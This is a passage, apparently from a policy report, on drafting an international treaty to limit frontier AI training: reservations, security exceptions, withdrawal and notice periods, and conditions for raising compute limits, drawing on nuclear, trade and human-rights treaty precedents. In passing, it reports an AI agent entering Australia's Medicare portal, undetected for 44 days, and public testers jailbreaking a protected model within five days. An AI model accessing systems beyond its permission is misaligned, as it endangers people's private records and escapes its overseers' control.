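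Sanctions on non-parties can come too late. The MIRI team offers North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a state that acquires dangerous technology, but the UN imposed its main sanctions only after North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. MIRI's view of superintelligence implies that a response is useless if it begins after someone has built one. This is the best argument for acting early, and it applies to chip controls and inspections as much as to air strikes.

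A drafter who wants the deterrent without Article XII could require parties to take evidence of a dangerous project to the UN Security Council within hours, and leave the UN Charter's rules on self-defence unchanged. The Council can lawfully authorise force against any state, including one outside the treaty. The United States and China could propose a resolution to do so without any other party's permission, but Russia, Britain or France could still veto it.

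## Reservations, declarations and security exceptions

A government can lawfully avoid all of these penalties if its duties never covered what it wanted to do. Suppose state A joins a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but exempts its own military laboratories from the ban. Whether A can do this, and how the other states can respond, depends on the legal device A uses and on what the drafters wrote about that device.

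### The default rules

If a treaty has no rules of its own on reservations, Articles 19 to 23 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply. A state must make a reservation in writing and send it to the other states. A state that makes a reservation when signing must confirm it when ratifying.

Article 19 allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The object-and-purpose test comes from a 1951 opinion of the International Court of Justice on the Genocide Convention. Until then, a state usually needed every other party to accept its reservation. The Court relaxed this rule because it wanted as many states as possible to join.

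A's exclusion would probably fail the test if the treaty's purpose is to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, since a military laboratory can build one as easily as a company can. It might pass if the purpose is to make commercial AI products safe. Drafters can help by stating in the first article that the limit covers armed forces. But often no court has the power to apply the test, so each government judges for itself. When Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it reserved the right to disregard any term that conflicted with Islamic law. Many European governments objected that this defeated the convention's purpose, but Saudi Arabia remained a party and kept its reservation.

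The other parties can respond to A's reservation in three ways.

| Response | A's duty to that state | That state's duty to A |
|---|---|---|
| B stays silent for 12 months, which counts as acceptance | Covers civilian laboratories only | Covers civilian laboratories only |
| C objects but lets the treaty apply between them | Covers civilian laboratories only | Covers civilian laboratories only |
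| D objects and refuses to let the treaty apply between them | None | None |

C gains almost nothing by objecting, because under Article 21 the excluded provision does not apply between C and A. D's objection does have an effect, but it also frees A's civilian laboratories from any duty to D. A can join without general approval, because its consent takes effect once one other state accepts the reservation.

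Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation applies in both directions. If state A exempts its military laboratories from a training limit, state B no longer owes A a duty to restrict its own. This reciprocity discourages reservations in treaties whose duties are owed separately to each partner. It does not discourage a reservation to a training limit, because B still owes the full duty to state C, and any model B trained beyond the limit would breach that duty. A would therefore be the only state with unrestricted military laboratories.

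Article 20 has a stricter rule for treaties among a limited number of states. If it appears that each state agreed to join only because the whole treaty would bind all of them, a reservation requires acceptance by every party. An AI treaty among five or six powers might qualify, but the drafters should state expressly that this rule applies. The problem hardly arises in a treaty between two countries, because a reservation by one amounts to a new offer that the other can refuse.

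The Vienna Convention does not say what happens to a state whose reservation is invalid. In 2011 the International Law Commission took the view that such a state is presumed to be bound without its reservation unless it has expressed a different intention. A state that had used a reservation to keep its military laboratories closed would no doubt say that it had never agreed to open them. The treaty should therefore state whether a state with an invalid reservation is fully bound or not a party at all.

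### Other ways to exclude a laboratory

An *interpretive declaration* is a statement of how a state understands a provision. State A could declare that it understands "training run" to mean work on a model intended for sale. That would exclude its military laboratories as completely as a reservation, and it would legally count as one, because the Vienna Convention's definition covers any statement meant to exclude or modify a provision's legal effect, "however phrased or named". The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in 1988 in the case of Marlène Belilos, whom a police board in Lausanne had fined over a demonstration. Switzerland relied on an "interpretative declaration" about the right to a court hearing, but the Court treated it as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the full duty to provide a hearing. A genuine interpretive declaration would choose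 between meanings the text allows, such as whether a run that stops for a week and then resumes counts as one or two.

An *opt-out* is a choice that the treaty offers, such as letting each party exclude military sites by listing them. Other parties cannot object to a state's list, because they accepted the option when they joined. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bans most reservations but lets a party exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, as China did in 2006. In 2016, an arbitral tribunal ruled that the exclusion did not cover China's construction of artificial islands, because China had repeatedly described the work as civilian. A state would have similar difficulty showing that an exclusion applied if its military laboratory shared a building, and perhaps a model, with a company that sells chatbots. An opt-out should therefore require the state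 to identify each site in advance.

With a *security exception*, A accepts the whole duty when it joins but may depart from it later if its security requires it. Every party has the same right, but the others do not know in advance how A will use it, and they may never find out that A has done so unless the treaty requires notice.

### What the drafter can choose

| Rule on reservations | Effect on participation | Effect on the duty |
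|---|---|---|
| Silence | Easiest to join | Each state can weaken its own duty, and often no court can apply the object-and-purpose test |
| Total ban | Some states stay out | Equal for all on paper, though states may write exceptions into national law |
| Closed list | States whose problem is on the list can join | Weaker only in ways that everyone knows in advance |
| Time limit | States that need a transition can join | Weak at first, then full if renewal is impossible or difficult |

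Suppose ten states have equal computing capacity. If a treaty bans reservations, six join, and it covers 60 per cent of the total. If it lets states exclude military laboratories, nine join, but each excludes a third of its capacity, so the treaty again covers 60 per cent. For a treaty meant to slow the industry as a whole, the two rules work equally well. If one dangerous model anywhere is enough to cause a disaster, banning reservations is better, because only the four states outside the treaty could lawfully train one. Under the permissive rule, all ten could, nine of them in their military laboratories.

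A closed list could allow an exclusion too small to do much harm. For example, the treaty could let each party keep a total of 64 H100s at military sites closed to inspectors. At half their peak throughput, these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision. However, few armed forces with serious AI ambitions would be satisfied with 64 chips, and a higher number would soon make the exclusion dangerous.

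Time limits have worked in other treaties. The statute of the International Criminal Court bans reservations but has let new members reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. France used this option and gave it up in 2008, about a year early. Under the Council of Europe's 1999 criminal law convention on corruption, reservations lapse after three years unless the state renews them, and a state that does so must explain to a monitoring body why it still needs them. Both periods are too long for AI. If the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 2,200 during a seven-year exclusion. A transition for military laboratories should therefore last months, perhaps just long enough to remove secret non-AI work from the buildings.

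### The American conditions on chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations to its articles. It allows reservations to its annexes, which contain most of the detailed inspection rules, only if they are compatible with its object and purpose. The US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force, and attached 28 conditions. One condition claimed a right for the Senate to make reservations despite the ban. Another required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The implementing law of 1998 repeated the rule on samples and let the president refuse an inspection of any facility if he determined that the inspection might threaten national security interests.

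The United States did not present either rule to the other parties as a reservation, but critics call them reservations in substance because they could have the same practical effect. Article IX of the convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so an American refusal would keep inspectors out just as a reservation would. A formal reservation would have given the other parties an opportunity to object, which the law did not. However, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, so a refusal would violate the convention and the other parties could respond to it as a breach.

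The rule on samples also weakens a safeguard against biased results. The inspectorate can normally send samples to approved laboratories in several countries, so that the inspected state does not check itself, but the American law allows only laboratories in the United States to analyse American samples. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticised the exemptions in 1998 and warned that other governments would copy them. No president is known to have used the power to refuse.

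Supporters of the conditions argued that a sample could reveal a company's manufacturing process or classified work, and that the United States could not control who examined samples abroad. They also wanted the president to be able to protect military secrets in unforeseen cases. Political necessity also mattered, since the treaty needed 67 votes with all 100 senators voting and passed with only seven to spare. The Senate rejected five more conditions, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify.

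An AI treaty would face the same demand over training records. A law that kept those records in the country would block the Oxford verification scheme, in which the inspected state sends its encrypted records to a neutral data centre abroad. Drafters could anticipate this by allowing a jointly guarded centre on the inspected state's territory. That would be less neutral, because the host could seize the building, but senators would have less reason to add their own condition. The treaty should also require each state to circulate its implementing law in draft, so that the others can object before they are bound.

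### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's (2024) framework convention on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, bans almost all reservations but does not cover most military and frontier work. It aims to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel. China did not take part and could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

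Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks the power to impose some of the duties on their constituent states. No country can use a reservation to exclude its armed forces, but none needs to, because Article 3 already leaves out "matters relating to national defence". The military laboratories of State A and every other party would therefore be outside the convention without any statement from them.

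The article treats national security differently from defence. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), this exception applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor. It applies only as far as the activity relates to national security. The convention still applies to ordinary police work and to dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes. These limits make the exception narrower than a bare reference to security would, but the convention gives no court a mandate to enforce them.

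A further exclusion, for research and development, matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very large model internally without coming under the convention. According to the explanatory report, a model released later would in principle have to comply, including in its design and development. Because of the exception for testing, the convention could also apply to an incident like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, if the agent could have reached patients' records. But Australia, which took part in the negotiations, has not signed.

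The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but each party can choose how to cover other private companies. It must declare either that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It can change this declaration at any time. Under the explanatory report, measures can be administrative or even voluntary, so a government may not need to pass a new law. A party cannot use its choice to escape its existing human rights obligations.

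By October 2026, three signatories had filed such declarations, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU made the same choice but will carry it out through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them in its declaration. It also declared that the convention would not apply in its Russian-occupied territory until it regains control there. The explanatory report accepts territorial exclusions only for a valid reason, which Ukraine clearly seems to have. A frontier AI treaty would need a similar rule to prevent a state from excluding part of its territory, such as an island, and building its data centres there.

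The convention relies on reports and discussion to secure compliance. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public bodies and companies. A conference of the parties, which has no fixed schedule of meetings, can discuss problems, interpret the text and make recommendations, but these are not binding. Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, although the explanatory report allows this function to be carried out within a government department. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on. The convention has no international inspectors, and nobody can impose a finding of breach on a party that disputes it.

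Twenty states and the EU had signed by 23 October 2026, among them Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified, at a ceremony in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Sud.ua, a Ukrainian legal news site, reported that the European Parliament had earlier approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. No other signatory appears to have ratified by early December.

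The convention is not in force because it does not yet have the five ratifications it needs, at least three of which must be by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth ratification, three full months must pass, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified before the end of December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. The Council of Europe's website already lists the EU as a party, but under the Vienna Convention's definition a treaty has no parties until it is in force.

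Legal scholars and campaigners have criticised these compromises. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The drafting group met in private, so the official record does not show which governments asked for these changes. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, has urged governments to commit to covering the private sector in full.

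There is also a reasonable case for general wording. A 2020 feasibility study gave three arguments for a framework convention: detailed rules would be premature, states would join a general text more readily, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Stoyanova herself argues that abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the duties, because courts and governments can read them together with existing human rights law. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, told Meta.mk that letting states adapt measures to their own legal systems was crucial for putting the convention into effect.

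Flexible terms may have helped persuade the United States to sign, but more than two years after the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius, no state has ratified it. General wording is easier to defend in a human rights treaty, where courts can develop the details case by case, than in a limit on training, where a company may finish a forbidden run before any court hears of it.

### What a state may judge for itself

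The best-known security exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. It lets a state withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers action under the UN Charter. For decades, governments disagreed over whether the words "it considers" put the whole exception beyond review.

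In April 2019 a WTO panel gave the first full ruling on whether panels can review measures that a state defends on security grounds. From 2016 Russia had required Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and had banned the transit of some goods completely. Ukraine complained, and Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security measures. The United States, a third party, also maintained that only the state concerned could judge them. The panel rejected that argument but decided in Russia's favour on the facts.

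| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does a war or other emergency in international relations exist? | The panel |
| Did the state take the measure during that emergency? | The panel |
| Which essential security interests are at stake? | The state, acting in good faith and explaining itself clearly enough |
| Could the measure plausibly protect them? | The panel, applying a low standard |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state |

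The panel noted that the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between the two countries and that other governments had imposed sanctions on Russia over it. Because the situation was so close to war, Russia did not have to explain its interests in much detail. A state relying on a less obvious emergency would have to explain more. The panel did not accept ordinary political or economic differences as an emergency, but its definition included "heightened tension or crisis". Under similar wording in an AI treaty, the United States or China might claim that their rivalry was an emergency and invoke the exception for years.

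In December 2022, other panels ruled that the United States could not use Article XXI to justify its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because global excess production was not the kind of emergency the article requires. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. Careful wording of a security exception therefore does little if the losing state can prevent a ruling from taking effect.

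Some later trade agreements leave tribunals even less to review. The USMCA lets a party apply measures it considers necessary for its essential security and does not limit this right to listed circumstances. A footnote in the agreement between the United States and Peru requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it. If an AI treaty had such a clause, a state could permanently close its military laboratories to inspectors by citing national security.

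### A narrow exception for an AI agreement

The following clause keeps the 2019 panel's division of roles but shortens the list of emergencies. It also limits which duties a state may suspend.

> (1) No Party may make a reservation to this Agreement. (2) A Party may delay or restrict an inspection, or omit details from a notice, if it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests during an armed conflict to which it is a party, or during an attack on its territory or essential services. It may not rely on this Article to exceed a limit on training, interrupt the recording of computing or delay an incident notice. (3) The Party shall notify the Secretariat before it acts or, if that is impossible, within 24 hours afterwards. It shall state the sites and duties affected, the emergency, how the measure protects its security, and when the measure will end. (4) The measure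 shall lapse after 30 days. The Party may renew it twice, for 30 days each time, with a new notice and updated reasons. Any further renewal requires the consent of two thirds of the other Parties. (5) At the request of any Party, the experts shall decide within 14 days whether the emergency exists, whether the measure could plausibly protect the stated interest, and whether the notice is adequate. They shall not decide whether the measure is necessary. If they answer no to any of these questions, the measure shall end at once. (6) Within seven days after the measure ends, the Party shall give inspectors access to the site and its records for the whole period.

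Suppose A is at war and wants to keep inspectors away from a laboratory that trains software for its air defences. If A gives notice on 1 March and renews twice, its right to refuse ends on 30 May, and inspectors must have access to the site and the records by 6 June. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could complete about 385 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in those 90 days. The exception is tolerable only because paragraph 2 keeps automatic recording on, so the other parties would see the running total pass the limit even while inspectors were kept out.

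An exception that lifted the training limit in wartime would remove the protection when the other parties most needed it, because war is when a government is most tempted to rush a dangerous system into use. Generals will raise the serious objection that a country at war should not have to stop at a limit its enemy may ignore. Without the exception, a government that believes its survival is at stake may still exceed the limit, but it would be in open breach, and other states would not have to accept its conduct as lawful.

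Washington's reaction to the steel rulings suggests that it would resist paragraph 5 in particular. If that paragraph had to be removed, the notice, the expiry date and the two-thirds vote would still stop A from turning a wartime exception into a permanent exclusion, although A could invent an emergency to use the exception for the first 90 days.

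## Withdrawal, expiry and the lifting of limits

A government that finds a security exception too narrow can still leave the treaty. How hard that is depends on how long the treaty lasts, how much notice a departing state must give, whether it must state reasons, and which duties it keeps afterwards. Someone also has to decide when a limit on AI training can be relaxed, and older treaties provide little precedent for this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. These treaties mainly regulate early withdrawal by individual states.

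### Terms and notice periods

If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave only if all the others consent, the parties intended to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. States can argue about what a treaty implies, so this rule is less strict than it looks. Most security treaties contain an express withdrawal clause.

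| Treaty | Duration | Notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) | 25 years, then a majority decides | 3 months | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
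| START I (1991) | 15 years, extendable by 5 at a time | 6 months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months | Extended once; expired in February 2026 |

In all five treaties, the departing state must explain which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

A fixed term makes it easier for a hesitant government to sign, but it can leave a gap before the next agreement takes effect. START I expired on 5 December 2009, and its successor did not enter into force until 5 February 2011, so for 14 months neither side could inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. The gap was tolerable because the two governments had fairly good relations and were already negotiating. A 15-year term would also be far too long for a fixed limit on computing. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the limit would be about 14 million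 times weaker by the end.

### North Korea's one day of notice

According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), the drafters of the NPT took most of its withdrawal clause from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. They added requirements that a departing state also notify the UN Security Council and state its reasons (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Bunn and Rhinelander report in *NPT Withdrawal* that Brazil complained during the negotiations that this would restrict the right to leave, and that the Soviet delegate agreed but justified the restriction by the Council's responsibility for peace. In their view, the three-month notice period exists so that the Council can examine a withdrawal and, if it threatens the peace, delay it, attach conditions or forbid it.

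North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea began cutting the inspectors' seals on 22 December 2002 and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The declaration, published in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), also denied any intention of making nuclear weapons.

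China opposed any Security Council action on North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), and the Council did nothing about it until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council then demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and the South China Morning Post reported that in May 2026 its UN envoy repeated that the treaty does not bind it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes that there is no definitive legal opinion on whether the country is still a party. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, describes how conference chairs kept North Korea's nameplate behind their desk instead of displaying it or throwing it away.

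A single sentence providing that a suspended notice lapses could close the legal loophole, but the political problem is harder to fix. In 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address any future withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier breaches. The resolution also urged suppliers to require inspections that continue after a buyer leaves. But Ford points out that the resolution is not binding, and that governments have acted on none of the other proposals. These include Germany's proposal to bar a state from leaving while it is in breach, and former IAEA official Pierre Goldschmidt's proposal that the Council decide in advance that such a departure threatens the peace.

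Iran may soon become the next case of withdrawal. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October that withdrawal was on the agenda of Iran's parliament. On 23 November, according to the Russian report *Fars* (Парламентская газета, 2026), the chair of the parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass the withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided.

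### What the United States did with six months

The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019 and suspended its own obligations the same day over Russia's alleged breach. The six-month notice period therefore gave Russia a last chance to comply but did not restrain the United States. On 18 August, 16 days after the withdrawal took effect, the US military tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. The United States had begun research on such missiles in 2017, which was lawful because the treaty prohibited flight tests and production but not design work. Two days after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, the United States broke ground in Alaska for missile-defence silos.

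Both cases suggest that a state will use a notice period to prepare whatever the treaty doesn't forbid. Even so, American forces did not deploy a launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024, nearly five years after the United States left the INF Treaty. One reason is that they had no old stock to bring back, because the treaty had required both sides to destroy their intermediate-range missiles within three years (treaty text in Los Angeles Times, 1987).

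North Korea took almost four years after leaving the NPT to test a nuclear weapon. An AI treaty that lets companies keep their chips for permitted work provides no such delay, because a state with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the day it left.

### What AI developers could do in the same time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated from METR's results that this length doubles every 4.2 months, counting tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR had published a shorter doubling time of 89 days in January, but later corrected some of its results downwards. It now warns that its tasks are too short to measure the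 best models reliably, so any figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation.

If the length doubles every 4.2 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/4.2) over a notice period of *n* months. The table also shows the number of operations that 100,000 H100s could perform in that period at half their capacity.

| Notice | Growth in task length without limits | Operations by 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 3.9×10²⁶ |
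| 4 months | 1.9 times | 5.2×10²⁶ |
| 6 months | 2.7 times | 7.8×10²⁶ |
| 12 months | 7.2 times | 1.6×10²⁷ |

The growth figures show how far a competitor outside the treaty could advance while a departing state waited. The last column shows how much training the departing state could do if it stopped obeying the limit on the day it gave notice, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. Even the shortest notice period would allow a run hundreds of times larger than the MIRI draft permits. Finke cites an estimate that American models are on average about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China stopped obeying the limit and the United States obeyed it for another six months, China might close most of that gap.

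A state that complied with the treaty until the last day of its notice period could still buy chips, collect data and put up buildings in the meantime. According to data Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. A long notice period therefore helps the remaining parties only if the treaty also stops the departing state from adding computing capacity during that time.

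### Leaving without the chips

Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, the agreement has unlimited duration, but a party may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the treaty's technical body 12 months' notice but, unlike under the NPT, need not say what those events were. During the 12 months, inspectors must be able to certify that the state will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. The state must hand over all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to a custodian approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face the draft's protective actions.

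Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for these duties. Other states might follow a withdrawing state, which could start a race, and a departing state that has visibly given up its hardware is less likely to be attacked. They concede that the duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They also worry that a country might join to buy chip-making equipment and leave once it has a supply chain, so the Council may cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling.

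Because the draft covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a departing state would lose nearly all the computing it uses for AI, including the chips that run hospital software and ordinary chatbots. At 2025 prices, the chips in a single data centre with 100,000 H100s are worth about $3 billion. The United States has the most to lose, and its consent matters most. Governments may refuse to sign a treaty that they can leave only by giving up nearly all their AI chips, particularly if they expect to leave because a rival outside the treaty has caught up. They would then have almost no AI hardware with which to compete against that rival.

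Ford makes a related argument about the NPT. He wants to deter almost every withdrawal but thinks it would be wrong to block them all, since a country facing conquest could have a sound reason to leave. He also considers it unfair to change the terms of exit after a state has joined. The first objection applies to the MIRI draft, but the second does not, because the draft's exit terms are in the text from the start. Scher and colleagues would reply to the first that no emergency justifies building something that would kill the builder too, but that answer satisfies only governments that already share their view of superintelligence.

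North Korea expelled its inspectors before it left the NPT, and a nuclear power that had decided to race would be no more likely to cooperate by shipping its chips abroad. The United States and China would also keep their seats on the Council during the notice period, and Article XV does not stop either from vetoing every proposed custodian. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that do not depend on last-minute cooperation. Each power could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, chips could require regular licences from several parties, or the parties could place important clusters in third countries. All of these would require parties to concede even more when they join.

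Some governments have proposed milder terms for other treaties. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, in 2004 France suggested that a state leaving the NPT should return nuclear technology it had acquired as a member, and Germany suggested that such technology should stay under inspection forever. An AI treaty could make the same distinction, letting a departing state keep the chips it had when it joined but not those it had obtained because it was a member. In the Paris climate agreement negotiations, AILAC, a group of Latin American countries, proposed that a withdrawal should take effect only once the state had fulfilled its current commitment, but the final text requires only a year's notice.

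Duties that outlast membership can work if an outside body can enforce them. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state leaves, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2024) warns that the European countries now withdrawing still risk claims from energy companies. Investors can take such claims to arbitrators and often collect the award from state property abroad. There is no comparable way to make a nuclear power that has left an AI agreement keep inspectors in its data centres.

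### Conditions for raising the limit

Finke asks what conditions should be met before the parties to an agreement raise its limit on training compute, which they could do in several steps. He assumes that the parties are the NATO countries and China, that a weaker state outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and that no party can switch off another's chips. Reputation would then be the main reason to comply.

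A good condition would have four properties. *Accuracy* means it tracks the real danger, even when companies work hard to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. *Verifiability* means all parties can tell when it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* means a state has a way out if its view of the risks changes, because otherwise it may cheat. *Precedent* means similar conditions have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That ranking assumes governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which neither Washington's nor Beijing's public statements yet suggest.

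| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Exit after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
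| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings seem generous, although an absence of incidents looks easy to check. Finke himself notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage incidents. More importantly, a year without incidents involving small models is weak evidence about larger ones. Incidents may also have gone unnoticed during that year, since OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover that its model had entered the Medicare portal.

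A joint global project would end the race between companies and let governments slow development when they thought it necessary. But it could become more powerful than any single member, which gives states a reason not to create it. If the limit could be lifted only once a particular country took part in the project, that country could keep the limit in force forever by staying out.

Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI, is the only option that rates high on accuracy. Its weakness is the choice of test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none found a method that worked on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result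 would have raised its limit because of a safeguard that soon failed.

Because nobody can yet write a good test for lifting the limit, Finke recommends leaving the test until later. The limit would apply from the start, and the agreement would end after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for further development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' agreement. If the parties had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months to match the fastest construction time for a data centre, so that a party could respond in time to an outsider building one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would not include a right to withdraw.

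### Which outcome happens by default

The two designs differ most when governments cannot agree. Under the MIRI draft, the limit continues unless both the United States and China vote to relax it, whereas under Finke's proposal it ends unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension. Suppose, for illustration, that after five years each country independently has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to keep the limit. Both want to keep it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases, so Finke's agreement ends slightly more often than it survives. Both want to relax it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases, so under the MIRI draft the limit continues 91 per cent of the time, provided that neither country withdraws.

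The MIRI draft is therefore much more likely to keep a limit that is no longer needed. A state that is behind could refuse to relax a limit that could safely be relaxed, because the limit holds back a stronger rival. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but only the Council can change the text. Finke's proposal carries the opposite risk, that a limit ends too soon. Scher and colleagues think that preparing for safe development could take decades. If they are right, an agreement that ends after five or seven years would be of little use. A single government that wanted to race could also end the limit by rejecting every condition.

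If companies know when a limit will end, they could also stockpile chips and begin very large runs on the first day after expiry, as Finke acknowledges. Raising the limit tenfold each year would let evaluators examine one generation of models before companies trained the next.

Neither design is clearly more stable. The MIRI draft discourages withdrawal, but a state that wants to leave has to choose between disarming under supervision and cheating in secret, and cheating may look safer. Finke's lenient exit reduces the temptation to cheat, but the other parties could lose a member in four months, and the largest companies would lobby for withdrawal throughout the five years.

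The MIRI draft does not rule out relaxing too soon either. Two governments eager for economic growth could raise the limit by agreement, without any finding by experts that it was safe. A compromise would keep the limit by default, require a technical finding before any increase, and let a departing state keep most of its property:

> (1) This Agreement has no fixed term. (2) A Party may withdraw 12 months after it notifies all other Parties and the UN Security Council of the extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests. If it suspends or retracts the notice, it must begin the process again. (3) During the 12 months the Party shall observe all limits, admit inspectors and add no AI chips. Days on which it fails to do so do not count towards the 12 months. (4) Before it leaves, the Party shall return the chips and equipment it obtained through this Agreement. It shall keep its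 other large clusters under continuous recording for 24 months afterwards, and remains responsible for earlier breaches. (5) Within two years the experts shall propose safety tests, which the Parties may adopt by a two-thirds vote. The training limit shall rise tenfold whenever the experts find these tests have been met, but no more than once a year. (6) Every five years the Parties shall vote on the training limit, which continues unless two thirds vote to end it.

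Under paragraph 3, North Korea's notice period would not have run while inspectors were locked out. It would probably have left anyway, but other states could have treated it as a party in breach and applied the treaty's penalties. Paragraph 4 is the main concession to governments that want to keep their chips. MIRI's researchers would have good reason to object to it, because a state that has left may train whatever it likes, and the recording only lets other states know that it is doing so.

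## Giving the agreement effect in national law

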